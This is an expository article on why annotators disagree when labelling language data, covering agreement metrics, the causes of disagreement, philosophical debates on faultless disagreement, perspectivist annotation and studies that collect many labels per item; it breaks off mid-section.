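# What annotator disagreement reveals in language datasets: difficulty, subjectivity and multiple correct answers

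## Labels, agreement scores and four reasons why annotators differ

Annotator disagreement occurs when annotators, the people who label language data, choose different labels for the same item, such as a comment or a pair of sentences. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, use these labels to train and test software. Annotators may differ because someone made a mistake, because the item is hard, because it has more than one reading, or because the answer depends on the annotator's values. For a long time most researchers treated all disagreement as a defect in the data, but many now treat part of it as information and have to work out which part.

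### How several labels become one

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They divide annotation into four stages. A team first designs the task by choosing the texts, writing guidelines and setting the list of possible labels. It then recruits and trains annotators and collects their labels. Next, it checks the quality of the labels. Last, it either repairs them or settles on a final set.

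Early choices affect how much annotators later disagree. One interviewee's team was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts and struggled to decide whether an interrupted exchange counted as one passage or three. They chose longer passages so that annotators would agree more often, but this meant they could no longer count how often the same insinuation came up.

A finished dataset normally records one label per item as correct, called the gold label. According to *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021), teams usually reconcile conflicting labels by hand or aggregate them, most simply by majority vote.

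In natural language inference (NLI), for example, an annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes a large NLI dataset built by showing online workers the caption of a photograph without the photograph. Each worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For about a tenth of the resulting pairs, four more people chose a label. Together with the writer's label, this gave each pair five labels, and any label with at least three votes became the gold label.

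One of their premises is "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella", paired with the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". The five labels were neutral, neutral, entailment, contradiction and neutral, so the gold label is neutral. The annotator who chose entailment perhaps took "costumed" to mean a fairy costume. The contradiction label is harder to explain and may be a slip, but nobody asked the annotator about it.

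Such splits are common. Among the 56,951 pairs with five labels, all five annotators agreed on 58.3%, about 40% had a gold label with one or two dissenters, and 2.0% had no gold label because no label received three votes. In 6.8% of pairs, the majority chose a different label from the one the hypothesis was written to fit. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure on ten kinds of speech and writing, from telephone calls to travel guides, and got almost the same figures: 58.2% unanimous and 1.8% without a gold label. In both datasets, most training pairs have only their author's label, so there is no record of whether other annotators would disagree.

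Rating toxicity requires a different sort of judgement. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) uses a common definition, under which toxic language is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. If a reply under a news story said "Did you even read the article?" (an invented example), one annotator might read it as a fair question and another as a sneer. Annotators also have to predict whether someone would leave, and the definition doesn't specify who. The choice of answers can affect the labels too. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of language models as labellers, one version of the question includes "hard to say" alongside not toxic, toxic and very toxic. If the only options were yes and no, an annotator with the same doubt would have to pick one of them.

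### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the chance that two different annotators of an item, picked at random, chose the same label. If *n* people label the item and *n<sub>k</sub>* of them choose label *k*, it is

$$A = \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose 100 people label a comment, 60 as toxic and 40 as not toxic. Pairwise agreement, the share of annotator pairs who chose the same label, is (60 × 59 + 40 × 39) / (100 × 99) = 5,100 / 9,900, or about 0.515. In the example of the woman with the umbrella, it is 0.3 because only three of the ten pairs match.

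Raw agreement flatters the data, because people who toss a coin between two labels also match half the time. Chance-corrected coefficients subtract this. Krippendorff's alpha, one of the most popular, compares two rates of mismatch:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D<sub>o</sub>* is the observed disagreement, the share of mismatched pairs among labels of the same item. *D<sub>e</sub>* is the expected disagreement, the share of mismatched pairs among all labels in the dataset, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Cohen's kappa applies the same idea to exactly two annotators and calculates chance agreement from how often each uses each label. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend alpha when not every annotator has seen every item, as is normal when a project recruits hundreds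 of people online.

Alpha is calculated over a whole dataset, so it can hide how much annotators disagree on any one item. Suppose the 60/40 comment is one of ten in a dataset, and all 100 annotators agree that four of the others are toxic and five are not. Alpha is then 0.90, a score most teams would be glad to report. If instead all ten comments split 60 to 40 in favour of toxic, alpha is about −0.01, even though the original comment has the same labels as before.

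For a single item, researchers often prefer entropy, which measures how evenly the labels spread:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of annotators who chose label *k*. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees. With two labels it can reach 1 bit, at an even split, and with three labels 1.585 bits. The 60/40 comment has an entropy of 0.971 bits, so by this measure it is very nearly as divided as an item can be. The umbrella pair has 1.371.

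All of these scores depend only on how many annotators chose each label. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) object that alpha and kappa "conflate ambiguity with unreliability", because vague sentences and careless annotators both lower the score. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can also agree because they all misunderstand the concept in the same way, so a high score doesn't guarantee good labels. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a university project that sorted television programmes by violence. After much effort, its coders agreed on a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

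### Error, difficulty, ambiguity and subjectivity

Several groups have listed reasons why annotators differ, and their lists don't match. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) summarises two of them. One has five entries: annotator errors and interface problems, vague labelling schemes, ambiguity, item difficulty, and subjectivity. The other has four, leaving out difficulty and adding missing information. Harvey and colleagues give a third list, with five entries. Most of the entries in these lists fit under four headings.

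An annotation error is a label that someone gives for an invalid reason. A random guess that matches the gold label is therefore still an error, although comparing it with the gold label won't reveal it. Bowman and colleagues found random guessing in an early batch of their checks, deleted it, and afterwards let only about 30 trusted workers do the checks. The researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed talked more about honest mistakes by annotators who were tired or who judged the mood of a text by its keywords instead of reading it.

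An item is difficult when it has one correct label that annotators often miss. In an invented NLI example, the premise is "All but a third of the 48 delegates voted" and the hypothesis is "Exactly 32 delegates voted". The correct label is entailment, but a conscientious annotator in a hurry could easily get it wrong.

Ambiguity means that the text or the instructions have several plausible readings that call for different labels. Bowman and colleagues give a pair of sentences, one reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, but the label is neutral if they may describe different events. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives an example of ambiguous instructions: in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", an annotator can mark Berlin as a place or an organisation, and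 both choices follow the guidelines unless these cover cities that stand for governments. Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" only for gaps in the instructions and call gaps in the data "impossibility", because better guidelines can fix the instructions, but filling gaps in the data requires more information about the item.

*In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) offers a test for telling ambiguity from difficulty. If even an expert would not know how to label an item, the item is ambiguous. The test is useful, but it relies heavily on experts. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) reports that medical experts, who knew that haemophilia causes a certain joint disease, marked a sentence as stating this, although it mentioned only a relationship between the two. Lay annotators read the sentence literally and marked nothing.

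A label is subjective when it depends on the values, experience or standards of the person judging. In an example from Kraus and Kroll, annotators must decide whether the remark "The pure misery in these men's eyes is heartbreaking. Bless them!" is evaluative religious speech. Two people can understand the words and the instructions identically and still disagree about what counts as religious. Zhang and colleagues distinguish causes of disagreement by what would reduce it. Extra context, expertise or time reduces disagreement caused by missing knowledge or haste, but not disagreement caused by different beliefs. Knowing that a disagreement is subjective does not settle whether both labels are correct.

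A single item can involve all four sources of disagreement. One example is a comment containing a slur that the insulted group has reclaimed. The comment does not show whether the writer belongs to the group, so some annotators assume membership and others assume the opposite. Some of those who assume the writer is a member still find the word offensive, whoever uses it. A few may not know that the group has reclaimed it, and an annotator near the end of a long shift reacts to the word alone. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, criticise much of the earlier work for tending to treat the differences in a dataset as either signal or noise, when both can be present at once.

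### Four ways to get the same split

Suppose first that the comment labelled toxic by 60 of 100 people contains a coded insult. Toxic is the correct label, but each annotator has only a 60% chance of recognising the code. About 60 of 100 annotators will then find the right answer, and the disagreement is due to difficulty.

Suppose the comment reads "What an idiot." If 60% of people think the writer is attacking the previous commenter and 40% think the writer is criticising themselves for a mistake, everyone labels correctly given their reading, and ambiguity alone produces the 60–40 split. Now suppose the comment is a plain insult to a politician, which everyone understands in the same way. If 60% of people think insults to public figures are toxic and 40% think politicians must put up with them, subjectivity produces the split.

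Carelessness can also produce a 60 to 40 split. If 20 of the 100 annotators pay attention and all choose toxic, while the other 80 click at random, about 40 of those 80 will choose toxic and 40 will choose not toxic. The majority then has about 60 labels, of which about 40 are random.

In every one of these cases pairwise agreement is 0.515 and entropy 0.971 bits. The cases also shade into one another. If a share *a* of annotators is attentive and each of them chooses toxic with probability *p*, while the rest toss a coin, the expected share of toxic labels is *ap* + (1 − *a*)/2. Setting this to 0.6 gives

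$$a\,(p - 0.5) = 0.1$$

and many pairs of values satisfy it. Everyone may be attentive with *p* at 0.6, or half of them with *p* at 0.7, or a fifth with *p* at 1. Nor does *p* itself reveal whether the attentive people differ because of difficulty, their reading or their standards.

Collecting more labels on an item in a single round would make the estimate of the 60% share more precise, but it would not show why the annotators split. The standard error is about five percentage points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000. Labels on other items can help to expose random clickers, who tend not to agree with other annotators on any item, and statistical models that estimate a hidden true label use this pattern.

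The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. If the comment is hard, the majority happens to be right, and better training would lead the minority to choose the same label. If the comment is ambiguous, keeping only the gold label discards a valid reading. If annotators apply different standards, the gold label reflects the standard that was more common among the annotators recruited, and a different group might produce the opposite label. If most annotators clicked at random, the team should collect the labels again from other people.

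Misjudging why annotators disagree can also harm them. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated widespread low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although unclear tasks or insufficient data were the more likely causes of disagreement on that scale. Background assumptions about a task are a weak guide to the cause. Gruber and colleagues note that the usual reasoning is circular, because people infer from disagreement that a task is subjective and then use that supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate.

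### From unreliability to human label variation

Agreement coefficients belong to a tradition that treats disagreement as a sign of unreliable data. If every item has one true label, then when two annotators differ, at least one is wrong, and a team that raises its agreement is presumably getting closer to the truth. Cohen published kappa in 1960, and much annotation work still uses it to judge reliability in this way.

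Aroyo and Welty challenged the assumption in 2015. They had asked online workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and the workers all agreed about it. Another reported that, with antibiotics in short supply, people had used the insecticide DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Some workers saw a treatment relation between antibiotics and typhus, others saw prevention, and a literal reader could say that the sentence states neither. Workers disagreed more when a sentence expressed a relation less clearly, so Aroyo and Welty called disagreement "not noise but signal".

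They also argued that stricter guidelines can remove disagreement without improving the data. For example, under one well-known set of rules, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky has come somewhere to escape the chaos of the capital counts as placing her in the capital.

These examples don't fully support their wider conclusion that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. The typhus sentence, on which the annotators all agreed, is some evidence that many items have a single answer. Their claim that disagreement is a signal was also broader than the slogan suggests, since disagreement could indicate a vague sentence, a badly defined label or a worker doing a poor job.

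Evidence of disagreement soon extended well beyond medical text. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, in *Learning from Disagreement* (2021), surveyed it across tasks ranging from marking parts of speech, which most people would call objective, to deciding whether one statement follows from others. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed "human label variation" as a common name for plausible differences between annotators, whether they come from ambiguity, uncertainty, subjectivity or several right answers. The term excludes errors such as slips of attention. Plank chose "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views in question cannot all hold. The definition separates variation from error, but Plank acknowledged that doing so in actual data remained an important challenge that researchers had largely overlooked.

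By 2026 the newer view is more dominant in the research literature than in everyday practice. In a systematic review of papers from 2020 to 2025, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) write that the prevailing idea of ground truth still treats human disagreement as technical noise. Interviewees told Harvey and colleagues that they aim for high agreement scores partly because outsiders expect them, even when they doubt the scores measure quality.

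Xu and Jurgens find that researchers who build models have steadily moved from predicting one consensus label to predicting the labels of individual annotators, the labels of groups of annotators, or the whole spread of labels. Most of this work models the annotators, and much less of it models the text or the design of the task, although the same text can be clear under one set of labels and ambiguous under another. They also warn that the disagreement these models learn from may mix real differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue.

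## When two conflicting labels can both be correct

Plank's term allows for two annotators to give one item opposite labels and both be right. Plural correctness, the condition in which more than one label for an item is valid, needs explaining because labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic" seem to contradict each other. It could arise in three ways. The annotators may have read the text differently, so that each label is true of what that annotator took the text to mean. They may have read it the same way but judged it by different standards. Or the label may be vague and the item a borderline case, as when one person calls a man with thinning hair bald and another doesn't.

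### Forty thousand people in a stadium

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) discuss a pair from Williams and colleagues' MNLI dataset. The premise is transcribed speech about what seems to be a baseball stadium. The speaker complains that it isn't large enough, starts to say how many it holds, breaks off, and recalls that "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there" on the day a pitcher reached a milestone. The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Three of the five annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction, so the gold label is entailment.

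Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that the majority followed the speaker, who thinks the place too small, while the other two thought that forty thousand people in one location is a lot. Both lines of thought are reasonable. Whether both labels are correct depends on what the hypothesis means, and two things about it are open. "Hold" could refer to the stadium's ordinary capacity or to the most people anyone could cram in. "Many" needs some number, however rough, above which a crowd counts as many. With two invented cut-offs, the labels come out like this:

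| Meaning of "hold" | "Many" means more than | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The most people it can take | 45,000 | Entailment |
| The most people it can take | 30,000 | Contradiction |
| Ordinary capacity | 45,000 | Entailment |
| Ordinary capacity | 30,000 | Neutral |

The last row is neutral because a stadium that can squeeze in 40,000 might ordinarily seat 35,000 or 28,000, and the speaker never finishes the sentence that would have settled it. So neutral, which no annotator chose, is also correct on a sensible interpretation.

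Once someone adds the missing details, the conflict goes away. "It doesn't hold many people for a big-league ballpark" and "forty thousand is a lot of people to have in one place" can both be true, and annotators who split over the original might well accept both.

It isn't obvious whether these annotators had different readings or different standards. Jiang and de Marneffe admit that the line is hard to draw, and give the pair "Then he sobered" and "He was drunk". A person can sober up from alcohol or from other drugs, so "sober" could have two senses, or one sense that leaves the drug unstated. A rough test is whether the writer could settle the disagreement by saying what they meant. The worker who wrote the stadium hypothesis could say which capacity they had in mind, but an explanation from the writer wouldn't help with the plain insult to a politician, because only the annotators' standards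 differ there.

Stating a standard can make two conflicting labels compatible or show that at least one is wrong. Suppose both annotators take "hold" to mean seats and compare the stadium with other ballparks. One, who can never get a ticket, thinks a ballpark holds many people only if it can seat everyone who wants to come. The other goes by the league average. If each writes down their own rule, both labels can be correct. If the instructions require everyone to use the league average, the labels still conflict, but at least one is now wrong, and an almanac could settle the question.

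### Can a disagreement be faultless?

Philosophers have debated a similar problem, mostly with examples about food and art. *Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Bob thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling, and Paul thinks she wasn't. Both have seen the films and thought about it, and nothing either could learn seems like it should change his mind.

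Kölbel then gives a short argument that no disagreement is faultless. In terms of labels, suppose Ann believes that a comment is toxic and Ben believes that it isn't. If it is toxic, Ben believes something untrue, and if it isn't, Ann does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake, even if nobody can tell which. Apart from ordinary logic, the argument assumes only that "it is true that the comment is toxic" is equivalent to "the comment is toxic", and that it is a mistake to believe what is not true. Anyone who thinks conflicting labels can both be correct has to reject one of these assumptions or explain why the argument doesn't apply.

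Realists accept the conclusion. Kölbel objects that the bluntest realism ignores an obvious difference between disagreements. People who disagree about how many others are in the room count again, but nobody investigates whether sardines are tasty. A milder realism, which Kölbel finds in earlier work by the philosopher Crispin Wright, grants that Bob and Paul both did everything they should have, although one of them ended up with a false belief. Kölbel finds it odd to call a method flawless if it leads a fully informed person to a falsehood. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends a view of this kind, on which both people follow the proper norm for forming beliefs even though, in at least some cases, one belief must be false. Applied to annotation, this would mean that neither annotator deserves blame, but the item would still have only one correct label.

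Contextualists say that the two people are talking about different things. On the simplest version, "apples are delicious" means roughly that apples taste good to the speaker, so one person can truthfully assert it and another truthfully deny it. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, objects that this leaves no disagreement. The two speakers would conflict no more than two people who say "My name is John" and "My name is not John". Yet people do answer "Wrong!" to claims about food, which would be a strange reply if those claims only reported the speaker's tastes.

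A contextualist can answer that people in a conversation share a standard, which they adjust as they talk. MacFarlane thinks this explains disagreement within a conversation but not between strangers. An adult who overhears ten-year-olds praising a knock-knock joke may think they are wrong about how funny it is, although the children don't know the adult is there. Annotators who work separately online are also strangers, but they all answer the same question under the same instructions, so a dataset's creators can give them a common standard. Cappelen and Hawthorne (2010), in *Reply to Lasersohn, MacFarlane, and Richard*, complain that relativists usually attack a crude version of contextualism. They add that people sense more disagreement the more they treat taste as a simple matter of fact.

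Relativists hold that Ann and Ben do disagree, because Ann asserts exactly what Ben denies, but that the claim can be true relative to one standard and false relative to another. Kölbel therefore revises the second assumption to say that it is a mistake to believe what is not true from one's own perspective. MacFarlane's *Making Sense of Relative Truth* (2005) calls a claim "assessment-sensitive" if its truth can depend on the situation of the person assessing it, as well as that of the person who made it.

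MacFarlane's version of relativism supports plural correctness less than it may seem to. In *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, Wright (2016) imagines an onlooker who hears Tim call stewed rhubarb delicious and Paul deny it, and who wants to say that neither is mistaken in any way. Wright remarks that this wish may fit popular ideas about relativism better than it fits MacFarlane's theory. If truth depends on the assessor's taste, an onlooker who loves rhubarb should say that Paul's claim is false. Someone compiling a dataset is in the onlooker's position. They can record that each label is correct by its annotator's standard, but if they call the comment toxic themselves, they apply their own standard.

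Most of this debate concerns words like "tasty", but it may also apply to inference between sentences. Davies (2021), in *Faultless Disagreement Contextualism*, argues that faultless disagreement doesn't need a special kind of word. If that is right, a plain phrase like "hold many people" could give rise to it too. The feeling that neither side is wrong doesn't settle the matter, because, as *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* points out, philosophers have used it as evidence both for and against contextualism, relativism and realism.

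### Borderline cases and unknown answers

Suppose the annotators agree that "hold" refers to seats, that the ballpark has exactly 40,000 of them, and that the comparison is with other big-league ballparks. They may still disagree about whether it holds many people, because "many" has no obvious cutoff. A ballpark with 60,000 seats clearly holds many people and one with 5,000 clearly doesn't, but removing a single seat never seems to change the answer.

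One natural view is that vague words have borderline cases, which competent speakers may label either way. Both labels are then permissible, although it is less clear that both are true. Epistemicists, most famously the philosopher Timothy Williamson, hold that even vague words have sharp boundaries. On their view, some exact number of seats is the smallest that counts as "many", though nobody can find out which. If they are right, the 40,000-seat ballpark has only one correct label, and the annotators' disagreement about it reflects difficulty.

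If "many" had an exact but hidden boundary, disagreement about it would be a strange kind of difficulty. An annotator who gets the arithmetic about the 32 delegates wrong can check it, but no amount of time, training or expertise would reveal where "many" begins. A majority vote wouldn't help either, unless there were some reason to think that people's guesses tend towards the truth. The expert test from *In Search of Ambiguity* would also wrongly classify such cases as ambiguous.

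Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, defends a related position, which Wright once held and later gave up for relativism. On this view, two people can have all the relevant information, use the same standards and disagree about the same claim without either being at fault, even though only one of them is right. Annotation data probably can't decide between these views, since all of them allow careful people to disagree.

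A dataset's creators can avoid such conflicts by choosing a cut-off. In *Data annotations as pedagogical hints*, Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026) had students mark photographs of skin lesions as showing no hair, some hair or a lot. One person can reasonably see "some" where another sees "a lot", and many of the students asked for clearer guidelines. Raumanns and colleagues took this as a sign that the students hadn't yet accepted disagreement as legitimate. But the request was reasonable, because the line between "some" and "a lot" is a convention. A team that needs consistent labels can draw that line, as long as it remembers that it has replaced a vague word with a more precise one.

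### Asking for one standard or for each person's view

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that a dataset's creators should decide in advance what they want annotators to do. In prescriptive annotation, annotators set aside their own opinions and apply one standard set out in the guidelines. In descriptive annotation, they give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. A social media company that needs a model to enforce its content policy wants prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful wants descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues think that most creators have chosen neither, and that the resulting data neither captures the range of opinion nor follows one standard consistently.

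The choice changes what a conflict between labels means. In an experiment comparing the two approaches, Röttger and colleagues asked their descriptive group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" One annotator can truthfully answer yes and another no, because each is reporting their own feeling. Simple contextualists think that "this post is hateful" already refers implicitly to the speaker, and the question's wording makes that reference explicit.

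It also has the problem that Kölbel sees in that theory. Kölbel imagines believing on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso, then looking at more paintings and deciding by Wednesday that this belief was false. It is still true that Kölbel preferred Matisse on Monday. Similarly, an annotator might feel on Monday that a comment is harmless and learn on Wednesday that it contains a coded insult. "I felt it was harmless" is still accurate, even though the annotator now thinks the comment was already hateful on Monday.

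Raumanns and colleagues describe prescriptive annotation as assuming a single correct label. That is fair only if "correct" means correct under the guidelines. A moderator can think a company's rule on insults to politicians is silly and still apply it correctly. If two companies have opposite rules, the same comment can have opposite labels in their datasets, and both labels can be correct.

An advantage of prescriptive annotation is that conflicting labels within one dataset point to a problem to fix, either a misapplied guideline or a flaw in the guidelines. Outsiders can also inspect the guidelines and challenge the standard itself. But no guidelines cover everything. Röttger and colleagues note that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and annotators use their own judgement where the guidelines don't settle the matter. With descriptive labels, it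 is hard to tell a real difference of belief from a mistake. Röttger and colleagues conclude that agreement scores on such data can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how difficult the items are or how well the annotators performed.

### Data perspectivism

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) use "perspectivism" to mean preserving people's differing judgements when building and testing models. In its weak form, a team gathers many judgements but may still reduce them to one label, by a vote or in a meeting where everyone has a say. In its strong form, the team keeps all the labels through training and evaluation. Cabitza and colleagues recommend this for medicine as well as for tasks most people would call subjective.

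One argument for keeping individual labels is that a majority label may represent hardly anyone. In one study of emotion recognition, raters on average matched the majority less than half the time. In another study, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none of them agreed with the majority on more than 89%. These figures are a good reason to keep the individual labels, but they don't show that the dissenters were right. A radiologist who disagreed with the majority on one image in nine may have misread some of those images.

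Perspectivism doesn't require more than one label to be correct. Cabitza and colleagues give distrust of the annotators as one reason to collect many labels, and they suggest that a model might learn typical human errors from those labels. Some researchers make the stronger claim that their labels have no single correct answer, and *Whose Values?* (2025), a study of the values people see in social media posts, adopts perspectivism for that reason. This claim needs a separate argument, because unmerged labels can be useful even when only one answer is correct.

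### Prejudiced and careless labels

The main objection to accepting more than one correct label is that if every view is valid, nobody can call a label wrong, whether it comes from a bigot or from someone who didn't read the comment. Kraus and Kroll focus on carelessness. They dispute the position that no response to a subjective task is more correct than any other, arguing that labelling data always contain some noise.

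Kölbel answers that the claim was only that some disagreements about taste are faultless. If Bob has forgotten what Mai Zetterling looked like, his belief that Grace Kelly was prettier may be mistaken even by his own standard, and he could find this out from a photograph. An annotator who skims a comment and misses the insult makes the same kind of mistake, so relativists can call careless labels errors.

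Cabitza and colleagues, like Plank, regard separating subjectivity from error as an unsolved problem, and they ask when it is possible at all. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, warn against removing annotators because they disagree with others. They suggest qualification tasks, checks on whether a person labels the same item the same way again, or control items so clear that nobody could reasonably disagree about them. Control items will catch someone who isn't paying attention, but probably not one slip by a careful person. Annotators can also record the rule behind each label, so that a reviewer can check whether the rule fits the text. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotation teams normally lose this link between label and rule.

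Researchers can handle wrong answers by setting limits on which labels are acceptable. In an example from Fleisig and colleagues, an annotator may reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". They complain that perspectivist researchers often don't state such limits, especially for contested ideas like toxicity, so people who object to a limit have nothing definite to argue with.

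Prejudice is a harder case. An annotator may read a comment carefully, understand it and sincerely judge that an ethnic slur is harmless. The label may be correct by that person's own standard, so Kölbel's answer doesn't help. A moral realist can still reject the label by saying that the standard itself is mistaken, and *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that realists can do so while accepting that some people who hold false moral views are not at fault. On MacFarlane's theory, the dataset's creators can assess the claim by their own standard and call it false. Under prescriptive guidelines that count slurs as toxic, the label is an error regardless of one's view of relativism. Each of these replies requires somebody to defend a standard, and perspectivism alone doesn't provide one.

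Fleisig and colleagues similarly criticize perspectivist researchers for not always saying whether a task has a correct answer, whose views should determine it, or whether all views count equally. They suggest choosing openly between giving everyone an equal say, which suits questions about a community's norms, and relying on people who know more, as in medicine. Fitting a separate model to each user wouldn't avoid this choice, since it could reinforce misinformation the user already believes.

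Dissent is also poor evidence of prejudice. In statistics, bias can simply mean distance from the average, but being far from the average label doesn't make an annotator bigoted. The annotator may belong to the group that a comment insults and know something the others don't, in which case the average label reflects prejudice. This is a strong argument against majority voting, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that two conflicting labels can both be correct. If the group member recognised an insult that everyone else missed, then the others are wrong, and the annotators disagreed because the item was difficult.

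### Stable splits

A split between annotators can recur even when one side is wrong, although researchers sometimes treat recurrence as a sign that both are right. A new group may divide in the same proportions because its members are clicking at random, since large groups of random clickers divide in much the same way each time. If the same annotators repeat their own labels, that is better evidence that they mean them, but they may still be mistaken.

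MacFarlane's *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) mentions a colour-blind person who calls certain green fruits "red". Nobody concludes that "red" is true of the fruits as that person uses the word. Yet if 5 of 100 annotators were colour-blind in this way, they might give the same wrong label every time they were asked, and a new sample of 100 would probably include a few more like them.

A label can still be wrong when nearly every annotator chooses it. In another of Jiang and de Marneffe's examples, the premise gives the percentage of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the hypothesis repeats the figure but adds "said the report", although the premise mentions no report. Of 100 annotators, 97 chose entailment and three chose neutral. Strictly speaking, the three are right, because the figure could have come from a source other than a report. The 97 are right only if the task lets people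 ignore small additions, as they do in conversation.

If an annotator labels the same item differently at different times, that doesn't show that only one answer is correct. Someone who says on Monday that a 40,000-seat ballpark holds many people, and on Friday that it doesn't, may be careless, or may be a competent speaker judging a borderline case, for which either answer was acceptable on both days.

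## Collecting fifty or a hundred labels for the same item

The examples so far have mostly assumed that we know how annotators split on an item. Real datasets usually have one to five labels per item, which is too few to tell an evenly divided item from one that nearly everyone agrees on. Several teams have therefore collected dozens of labels or ratings per item, mostly for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

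### What five labels can miss

Suppose that, of all the people who might label a comment, 60% would call it toxic and 40% wouldn't. A team picks five of them at random. The chance that at least three choose "not toxic" is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.4^{k}\,0.6^{5-k} \approx 0.32$$

so about a third of the time the gold label will be the one that most people would reject. About 9% of the time all five will agree, and the team will have no sign that the comment is contested. With 100 annotators, the less popular label wins less than 2% of the time, and a unanimous vote is practically impossible.

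The standard error of a share *p* estimated from *n* labels is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 60% of annotators would give a comment one label and 40% would give it another, the standard error of the estimated share is 0.22 with five labels, 0.11 with twenty, 0.07 with fifty and 0.05 with a hundred. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, so most of the improvement comes from the early labels.

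Small samples also make items look more settled than they are. With two possible labels and five annotators, entropy can only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. For the 60/40 comment, the average across samples of five is 0.80 bits, although the true figure is 0.97.

A close vote among five annotators isn't good evidence that people in general are closely split either. If 90% of people would choose the same label, five annotators will divide three to two about 8% of the time. When a dataset has many easy items and few contested ones, a fair number of its three-to-two votes will come from the easy ones.

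### Fifty people with a slider

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement in NLI is just noise around one right answer. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 online workers. Workers moved a slider, rather than choosing a label, to show how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise. The slider ran from definitely false to definitely true, and the middle meant that the premise didn't settle the matter. Positions were recorded from −50 to 50, but workers saw no numbers.

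Of the 509 workers, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed 14 whose ratings agreed unusually poorly with other people's and 37 who had given fewer than 15 usable ratings. They also dropped pairs left with fewer than 15 ratings. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. Removing people who disagree with everybody else could remove sincere dissenters along with people who clicked at random, which would make the remaining data show more agreement.

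They then rescaled each worker's ratings within a batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Otherwise, a worker who usually pushed the slider all the way and one who usually moved it only a little would seem to disagree even when they had the same opinion.

If each pair has one true answer and people miss it by random amounts, the ratings should form a single bell curve, or Gaussian. A harder pair would have a wider curve, but still only one. If people fall into separate camps, a mixture of several Gaussians should fit better:

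$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$$

Here *μ<sub>k</sub>* is the centre of the *k*-th component, *σ<sub>k</sub>* is its spread and *w<sub>k</sub>* is its weight, roughly the share of ratings that belong to it. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held out ten ratings and fitted both models to the rest, 29 on average. The mixture could have a single component if one was enough. They then checked which model gave the held-out ratings a higher probability, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Testing on held-out ratings matters because a model with more components can nearly always match the ratings used to fit it more closely.

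For most pairs the two models did equally well, so one centre was enough. When the models differed, the mixture usually did better. In 20% of pairs the mixture had a second component with a weight above 0.2, and it rarely had a sizeable third component.

Some of these divisions were about the meaning of a single word. Raters disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully, and whether something must be true if somebody confesses it.

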